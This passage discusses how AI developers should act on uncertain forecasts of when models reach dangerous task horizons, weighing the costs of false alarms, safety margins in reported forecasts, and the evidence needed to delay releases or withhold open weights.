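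Suppose AI models become dangerous at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and a safeguard takes a year to build. From a horizon of 40 hours, models would reach 167 hours in about seven months if the 3.6-month doubling time continued, and in about 14 months if the seven-month doubling time returned. A developer who waits to learn which rate is right will be too late if it is the faster one, so that developer should start building now even if the faster rate has only a one-in-ten chance of being right.

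Under this rule, 19 in 20 alarms about dangers with a 5% probability will be false, and people may stop listening. Safeguards against misuse in biology or cybersecurity also obstruct legitimate researchers, and delays give an advantage to competitors who take less care. Companies feel these harms sooner than the harm from a missed threshold, much of which would fall on other people. That is a reason for outside reviewers to examine the estimates of F and M as closely as the forecasts.

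Evaluators should report the range of dates they actually expect and state any safety margin separately. If they shift a date earlier to be safe, nobody can score the forecast fairly. If a safety team and a regulator then add their own margins, no one knows how large the total margin is.

The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. Repeating a test with a larger budget or adding harder tasks takes few resources and is easy to undo, so a weak warning is enough to justify it. Delaying a release or limiting access requires stronger evidence. Less evidence can justify a delay when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
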